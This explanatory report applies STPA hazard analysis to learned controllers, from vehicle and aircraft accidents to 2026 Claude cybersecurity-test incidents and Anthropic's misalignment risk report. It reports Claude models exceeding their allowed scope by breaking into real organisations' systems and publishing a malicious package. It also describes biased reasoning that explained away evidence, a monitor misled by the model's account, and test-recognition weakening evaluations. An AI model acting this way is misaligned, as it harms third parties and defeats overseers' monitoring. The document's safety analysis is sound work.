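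Cruise had a reason for the rule. A stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash, and people in San Francisco had complained about stranded Cruise vehicles since 2022. In STPA's terms, withholding the command to pull over can be hazardous when no one is under or against the car, and giving it can be hazardous when someone is. An analyst could have identified this variable without accident data, because people hit by cars are known to sometimes end up underneath them.

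In STPA's fourth step, the analyst asks how the car could fail to register the person. Cruise's software had been tracking the woman accurately, but seconds later it lost her location when it was most needed. Uber's software had discarded its record of the pedestrian when her label changed. A design that kept the car stationary until it had accounted for everyone it had recently tracked would have covered the Cruise case, though it would probably also have stranded more cars.

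In November 2023 Cruise recalled its software. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car might try to pull over after some collisions when it should remain stationary. By this description, the fault was in the car's response as well as its sensing.

The investigation was less independent than the NTSB's. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that Cruise commissioned it and that the published document combines 109 pages by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly on who knew and said what, with 86 pages of technical analysis by Exponent, from which some passages were removed. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. These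 limitations don't make the technical findings wrong, and the findings are unflattering to Cruise, but outsiders cannot check all of them.

### Tests with an open door

Before releasing a language model, companies test how well it could carry out a cyberattack. In one kind of test, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2026 Anthropic ran such tests on Claude models in environments that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either of them knowing, as Anthropic explained in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, models reached the internet and broke into real organisations'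 systems.

The test designers' system model contained two false assumptions, that the environment was sealed and that the target company did not exist. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that its engineers normally check whether an invented name belongs to a real company or website, but for one exercise they missed a little-known site. The instructions also never stated which systems the AI model was allowed to attack. That safeguard looked unnecessary because everything within reach in a sealed environment would be part of the exercise.

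The models interpreted their situations differently across the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the run, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, then also assumed that outside systems were part of the exercise.

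In July Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to these false beliefs, and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to hold them. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised this view, finding that the models had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real but had tended to disregard it or explain it away. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, they judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

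Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fill in a language model's process-model box by reading its reasoning. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that the model was less certain than it said it was, but the company treats those readings as inconclusive.

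Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 partway through the run and changed what it saw. At one decision point, clearer signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. Mythos 5 still went ahead in nearly half of the reruns, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from publishing the package by that route. A wrong process model therefore cannot fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Some of the fault lay in its control algorithm, because it often went ahead even when it had reason to think the internet might be real.

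Opus 4.7 responded much more to being told that access was not permitted than to further evidence that the company was real. With that further evidence, the model engaged with the target in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent without it. A notice on the target system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. A context table built around "real or simulated" would therefore have used the wrong variable for this model. These results are limited because the reruns used simulated responses from the outside systems and relied on other language models to classify the results.

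Anthropic has since changed its advice and now recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording restricts what the controller may do whether or not it has access, while the other may put a false value into its process model.

A false process model can spread from a controller to its monitor. When one of Anthropic's monitoring systems was given the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. A monitor is therefore a poor check on a controller's process model if it relies on the controller's account of the environment.

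Someone could have tested the connection beforehand. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that testers should now verify that configuration before every evaluation. The company had also described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models. But it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

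Such a test is difficult to build. Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had first described their surroundings as simulated, which was correct this time. The result suggests an improvement, but a simulation cannot fully show what a model does in a real setting, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Other behavioural tests have much the same problem. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

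### What investigations leave out

| Event | What the system model assumed | What the controller took to be true | What was wrong | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots recognise unintended trim and correct it at once, whatever else is happening | MCAS: the wing's angle is too steep. Pilots: something is pushing the nose down; the rest is uncertain | The description of the pilots; MCAS's process model | Studies from 1996 and 2002; the Air France crash of 2009; the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight |
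| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks; the operator watches the road | A vehicle, an unknown object or a bicyclist, not heading into the car's path | Both models | A path-like pattern and no-crossing signs on the test route |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | The car can tell collisions apart; pulling over after a side impact is safe | A side impact; the woman's location unknown | The process model, and a rule that relied on it | Common knowledge that people can end up under cars; the car's own earlier tracking |
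| Claude models, 2026 | The test is sealed off and the target is fictional | Usually a simulation; for two models, systems that belong to the exercise | Both models, and partly the control algorithm | A check of the connection; milder cases in earlier models |

Every row of the table includes a wrong system model because the accidents were selected for having one, so the table is not evidence that wrong models are common. Suppose that four products have accidents caused by serious errors in their system models. The four investigations could read the same whether 1,000 products contained such an error or only eight did, even though an error would lead to an accident 0.4 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Telling the cases apart would require counting the wrong models that did no harm, and investigators seldom have a reason to look for those.

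Before some of these accidents, the same mismatch between model and system had occurred without causing one. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots were just as wrong, but the crew landed. If a mechanic had fixed the sensor overnight, the flight would probably have left little more than an entry in a maintenance log. Two of the three known flights with the fault crashed, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often the fault is fatal. Investigators examined the flight that landed because the same aircraft crashed on its next one, and if other crews coped with such a fault elsewhere, they are missing from the count. Similarly, the Uber car had already passed the same spot once that evening without a collision, with the same gap in its software.

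Of these accidents, the Claude incidents come closest to having a known rate. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations and says that models stayed inside the environment in the vast majority of runs. A false statement in the system model therefore caused no harm in nearly all runs, which is also why it remained uncorrected for months. But the 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access. Calculating how often an open connection leads to a break-in would require the number of runs in which the connection was actually open and the model had some reason to use it.

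The count of failures can also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident, which happened in January but was not found until August. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and OpenAI later reported that the misconfiguration at Irregular had given OpenAI's models internet access too. Those reports add incidents but not independent errors, since Irregular traces them to the same underlying issue.

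Outsiders often rely on the company to tell them that its model was wrong. Cruise at first told some regulators only that its taxi had stopped after hitting a woman. A database entry based on that account would have recorded a collision caused by another driver, with no sign that the taxi had responded wrongly. Less serious errors are even less likely to become known outside the company, because when a car misreads a minor bump and pulls over, no one is hurt and no police report is filed.

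Hindsight particularly affects the last column of the table, because investigators know which assumption failed and can search for warnings about it. Before the crash, Boeing's engineers were relying on many assumptions, and some that turned out to be harmless may have had just as many warnings against them. Uber could have noticed the brick path. To show that a competent review would have picked it out, someone would need to give reviewers the whole 11.2-mile route without telling them where the crash happened, and count how many flagged that spot.

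## Hazard analyses of systems with learned controllers

Analysts who study a system before it has had an accident cannot know which of their assumptions will fail. If the controller is learned, training also leaves two boxes in their system model blank. The analysts can fill these in themselves, or they can design the system so that the contents matter less.

### What analysts have written in the boxes

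In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on STPA for systems with learned parts and proposed an extension called DeepSTPA. It adds control loops for collecting data and training the network, and it divides the network into layers so that analysts can look for causes inside it. The added loops are useful because people run them, and an analyst can ask those people why they chose the training data and why they decided the network was ready. The layers are harder to use. Each has a definite place in the computation, but often no one can describe its function, so dividing the network this way may not help an analyst find causes.

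Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, also look beyond the network, pointing out that an AI system can be a controller when it acts on the world and a controlled process when developers train it and people supervise it. In the outer loop, where the AI system is the controlled process, the developers are the controllers, and their process model is what they believe about their network. Analysts can work out this model by reading the developers' documents and asking them questions.

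Barrett and colleagues offer prompts for analysing an AI as a controller. The prompts link the ways any control loop can fail, such as through an inadequate control algorithm or a faulty process model, to known characteristics of AI. They can help an analyst include causes they would otherwise omit, but only experiments can show whether a particular network has the problem.

The framework covers one simple kind of control loop during operation. It leaves out systems with several AI agents, AI that changes its own training, and controllers that are part human and part machine. It also doesn't address alignment (whether an AI system's aims match what its developers intended), so it is little help in analyzing one of the main reasons a capable controller might give an unsafe command. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the framework on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.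 The demonstration shows that analysts can apply the framework, but not that the scenarios match what real agents would do.

### Assuming that the controller may command anything

The main alternative to modelling how the controller chooses commands is to assume that it may issue any command its interface allows, at the worst possible moment. If the rest of the system still stays out of hazardous states, analysts don't need to know why the controller chose a command. Run-time assurance applies this idea by using a simpler component to check each command and override unsafe ones.

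Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a design of this kind in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. They planned a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet already equipped to test experimental controllers, and it would carry a safety pilot and a test engineer.

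Three safeguards stand between the network and a crash:

| Safeguard | What it watches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Distance to the lead aircraft; edge of the permitted airspace | Replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one |
| Envelope monitor | The aircraft's own state, such as speed and angle of attack | Hands control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Everything else, and the other two safeguards | Takes over |

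The network sends target pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the filter. The filter's output goes to a selector, which passes either that output or the pilot's command to the aircraft.

The filter solves a small optimisation problem each time. Let u_des be the command the network wants and u the command the filter sends. The filter picks the u that makes

‖u_des − u‖²

as small as possible while satisfying a list of safety constraints. Each constraint is based on a function h of the aircraft's state, which is zero or more when the state is safe. The constraint is

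dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the boundary and grows with h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the aircraft cannot cross.

As a simplified case, suppose the wingman must stay at least 50 metres from the lead, and the filter can set the closing speed directly. Then h is the distance in metres minus 50. With α(h) = 0.1h, the closing speed in metres per second may be at most a tenth of h. If the network always commands a closing speed of 12 m/s, the filter does the following.

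| Distance to lead | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 20 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 150 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 100 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 60 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 50 m | 0 | 0 |

The constraint limits only u and does not depend on u_des. The aircraft therefore stays at least 50 metres away whether the network outputs 12 m/s, 500 m/s or a random number, and a proof of this would still hold after any retraining. ModelPlex's check on commands gives the same independence from the controller.

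### What the analysis required of each part

Hobbs and colleagues start from five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. From these they derive six hazards, including loss of safe separation, loss of control and an excessively aggressive manoeuvre. They then ask when each signal in the control structure would be unsafe.

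The table gives only one cause for a network command that leads to a hazard, which is training that did not account for the safety constraints. The matching requirement is to penalise violations during training, use the filter during training, or both. This requirement concerns how engineers make the controller, and a reviewer could verify it by reading the training code without learning how the network flies. The other entries cover a network that sends nothing, fails to record its data, or sends its command too early or too late. They lead to requirements for a default output, an alert to the pilot and a shared clock.

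In total, the network's signal to the filter produces five numbered requirements, and the filter's signal to the selector produces 16. Most of the analysis has moved from the network to the filter, as the any-command assumption intends. Some of the 16 are:

- The filter must work throughout the range of flight that the envelope monitor allows, because the aircraft might otherwise reach an angle of attack that the filter's designers had not considered.
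- It must check whether position reports are reasonable given the aircraft's history and limits, and alert the pilot if they are not.
- If the network goes silent, the filter should use the network's last command in its calculation.
- Its output must be in the units the selector expects. A speed of 300 means something different in knots and in feet per second.
- If someone has switched the filter off, the interface must warn them before they switch it back on while the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the airspace.

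While working through the signals, the team also realised that the crew, the network and the filter needed more feedback between them, and added it to the system model. It found that the crew would need to enter new airspace limits in flight, and recorded the assumption that they would do so only while the safety pilot was flying. STPA can therefore help analysts notice omissions in their own diagram, at least when an omission makes a step of the analysis awkward.

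One of the added signals carries the network's status and an "explanation of plan" to the crew. An accurate explanation would supply part of what is missing from the control-algorithm box. But a network trained to output pitch, roll, speed and yaw does not produce explanations, so engineers would have to build something that does and then check whether its explanations are accurate.

This analysis involved no comparison with a running system because its purpose was to set requirements before anyone built one. The planned tests would have started with simulated lead aircraft and included checks on the simulation data. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early work in a multi-year project.

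An earlier flight test, Have Raider, suggests one way to make the comparison. It used a conventional controller for the same formation task. An automatic collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have intervened, while the safety pilot remained responsible. Engineers could run a new filter the same way and look for moments when the pilot took over but the filter would not have intervened. These would point to errors in the filter's model without exposing anyone to its mistakes, and would be most informative when the pilot had noticed something the filter has no variable for.

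### What still needs validating

The any-command assumption removes the need to describe the control algorithm, but the safety argument then depends on other descriptions being right.

The filter needs an accurate model of the aircraft. In the table above, the closing speed changed instantly, which no aircraft can do. A wingman that is closing at 20 m/s and can reduce this by 2 m/s every second needs 100 metres to match the lead's speed, so the filter has to start slowing it 150 metres from the lead. If the real aircraft slows more gradually than the model predicts, it will come closer than the 50-metre limit.

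The filter also has a process model, which can be false. If the position reports place the lead 20 metres too far away, the filter will allow the wingman to come within 30 metres while calculating a distance of 50. In the Have Leash design the same reports go to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the crew, so one bad sensor can give all four a false position. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to catch this by looking out of the window, the only source of information that does not come through the aircraft's sensors. The robot shield described earlier had no second source to check a wrong laser reading against.

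Some dangers are outside the filter's process model. Jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, can make a wingman lose control. The filter might send the wingman into it, since a path that avoids a collision can still pass through jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues identify this scenario and state that knowledge of jet wash is outside the filter's scope, so the safety pilot has to watch for it. They also give a rule for training the network to avoid jet wash, staying 50 feet from the lead's path over the last 60 seconds, but call it an oversimplification.

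The filter's collision-avoidance formula likewise includes the positions of only two aircraft, the wingman and the lead. The test plan assumes that no other aircraft will be close, except perhaps one taking photographs at a safe distance. But private aircraft may legally fly in part of the area, possibly without radio contact with the test team, and if one approaches, the safety pilot must take control. These arrangements are sensible for a flight test, but they mean that the any-command assumption offers no protection against jet wash or stray aircraft beyond what the pilot provides.

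Hobbs and colleagues go further and assume that if conditions fall outside those they foresaw, the pilots or the ground crew will notice. Their analysis depends heavily on this assumption, because it covers everything missing from the system model. Boeing and Uber made similar but narrower assumptions about people whose job was to step in. A test pilot on a short, planned flight is much more likely to be alert than someone on a repeated drive through Tempe, so the assumption is more reasonable here than it would be for an aircraft in regular service. The analysis does include scenarios in which the pilot is distracted, impaired or unable to see the lead.

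An override also requires a safe command to be available. A wingman 100 metres from the lead and closing at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to slow down but has only 50 left. Every available command then breaks the constraint, and the optimisation problem has no solution. Designers of such filters try to keep the aircraft out of these states, which they can do when they know the physics. In some rows of Thomas's reactor table, closing the steam valve and leaving it open were both hazardous, so no check on commands could help.

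The learned controller affects how often a safety filter has to override it. Suppose the filter misses one unsafe command in 10,000. With a network that needs correcting once in 100 flight hours, an unsafe command would get through about once in a million hours, but with one that needs correcting 100 times an hour, this would happen about once every 100 hours. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers should set acceptable rates for missed detections and false alarms during design, but whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the network.

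Even this calculation assumes that the filter's failures are unrelated to the network's demands. They may be related, since a confusing position report can cause the network to command a dangerous action and the filter to let it through. Training with the filter switched on could also raise the number of demands, because a network shielded from the consequences of flying too close is less likely to learn to keep its distance. Have Leash would have tested networks trained with and without the filter. Engineers therefore need to measure the network's behavior unless the override is close to perfect, but they don't need to know how the network chooses its actions.

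### A few actuators and a connected computer

The same approach is much harder to apply to a language-model agent, meaning a language model that can take actions such as running code and using the web.

| | Network flying the wingman | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Pitch, roll, speed and yaw, within set limits | Any program or message it can write |
| From command to effect | Laws of flight, which engineers have measured | Whatever the receiving computers and people do |
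| Commands available later | The same four | May grow as the agent obtains tools or access |
| Fallback | A pilot takes over | Stop the agent and ask a person |

An analyst cannot bound the effects of one program by studying a similar one, because two programs that differ by one character may do completely different things. This is a greater difficulty than the number of possible commands. There are infinitely many possible pitch commands between two limits, but engineers can calculate what happens across the whole range because similar commands have similar effects.

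A wingman still has the same four controls after it pitches up, but an agent that writes a program, finds a password or persuades someone to act for it has gained new ways to affect the world. The list of control actions from the start of the analysis is then incomplete. Any-command reasoning would have to include everything the agent could do with these new abilities. An agent on a well-connected computer may be able to do anything a skilled intruder with the same access could do. A list that included all of this would be nearly complete but of little use, because almost every hazard would be possible.

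Developers can make the assumption useful again by reducing what the agent can reach. If it runs on an isolated machine that contains nothing valuable, the worst command does little harm, even if the agent is wrong about its surroundings. The safety argument then depends on the isolation, which engineers can test. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, the machines were supposed to be isolated but were connected to the internet. An any-command analysis based on the designers' description would have covered every action inside a sealed environment but missed the break-ins. Anthropic adds that the models in these tests ran without the cyber safeguards it ships with released models, as is standard in such tests.

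Isolating an agent also removes most of the reasons for having one, so developers usually allow more access and add other safeguards. Some block actions, as the filter does, and others review records afterwards. A review can prevent a harmful action from being repeated but cannot stop the first one, so it comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Either kind of safeguard may use another language model to judge what the agent is doing, which adds a second learned controller to the loop, with its own blank boxes.

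Stopping an agent is not always safe. If it is stopped after changing half the settings on a server, the server may be in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never begun. In the Have Leash design, a trained pilot is ready to fly the aircraft from any state the envelope monitor allows, but a person who takes over from an agent may first have to find out what it has been doing.

### An outside check on a safety claim

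Because it is so hard to bound what a connected agent can do, a developer claiming that its agents are safe has to argue partly from their dispositions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment. Several of its eight main claims correspond to parts of a hazard analysis.

| Anthropic's claim | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | What the controller can do without anyone noticing |
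| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | The control algorithm |
| Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | The safeguards, given a mostly sound controller |
| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The safeguards, given an unsound controller |
| Threat modeling is sufficient | The completeness of the scenarios |

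The fourth row comes closest to the any-command assumption, because it concerns whether the safeguards would hold if the controller were generally untrustworthy. Anthropic judges this only "somewhat likely", so the argument also depends on the claims about what the models can do and how they choose. For the filter on the wingman, by contrast, engineers could aim for a proof. The last row is a completeness claim and, like any other, holds relative to the threats and pathways the company's analysts described.

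METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

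METR therefore accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. It relied on the first row of the table and had doubts about the rows below it. This affects how long the conclusion holds, because an argument from limited capabilities covers only the models it describes and has to be made again for each more capable one, whereas a safeguard that could contain any controller would still work after retraining. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

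The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since details of what monitoring misses could help people evade it. But readers of the public report cannot correct for the omission, because they do not know how many examples were withheld or how serious they are.

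Jurkovic and colleagues describe their external review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's description of its models and safeguards without testing either. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR says that none of METR's conclusions changed during the company's review. A desk review like this can find weak steps in an argument, and this one did. It is less likely to reveal something the company failed to notice, because that would be missing from the internal report too.

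In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already questioned the evidence about how the models choose their actions. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the alignment assessment. The August report lists the same possibility as a limitation.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence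 that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still had to trust its reading of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

### Checking assumptions after release

Both reviews examined models from one point in time. Two standards for automated vehicles call for manufacturers to keep checking after release. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by shortcomings in the design or specification rather than by malfunctions, such as when a working sensor misreads a scene. It requires manufacturers to plan how they will monitor vehicles in the field and to evaluate and address any new risks this reveals.

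UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. Under the standard, manufacturers should use safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in that argument. If a claim depends on pedestrians rarely crossing at a certain place, the manufacturer should count how often they do. If they cross more often than assumed, the argument has a false premise, even if nobody has been hurt.

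For the formation flight, engineers could count how often the filter intervenes, how often the position reports disagree with what the pilot sees, and how often a third aircraft comes close. Each count would test an assumption that the any-command argument needs. A jump in the filter's interventions after retraining would also be an early sign that the new network behaves differently, and engineers could see it without knowing what had changed inside the network. The pilot's unexplained takeovers would be worth recording too, because an indicator can track only an assumption that somebody has written down.
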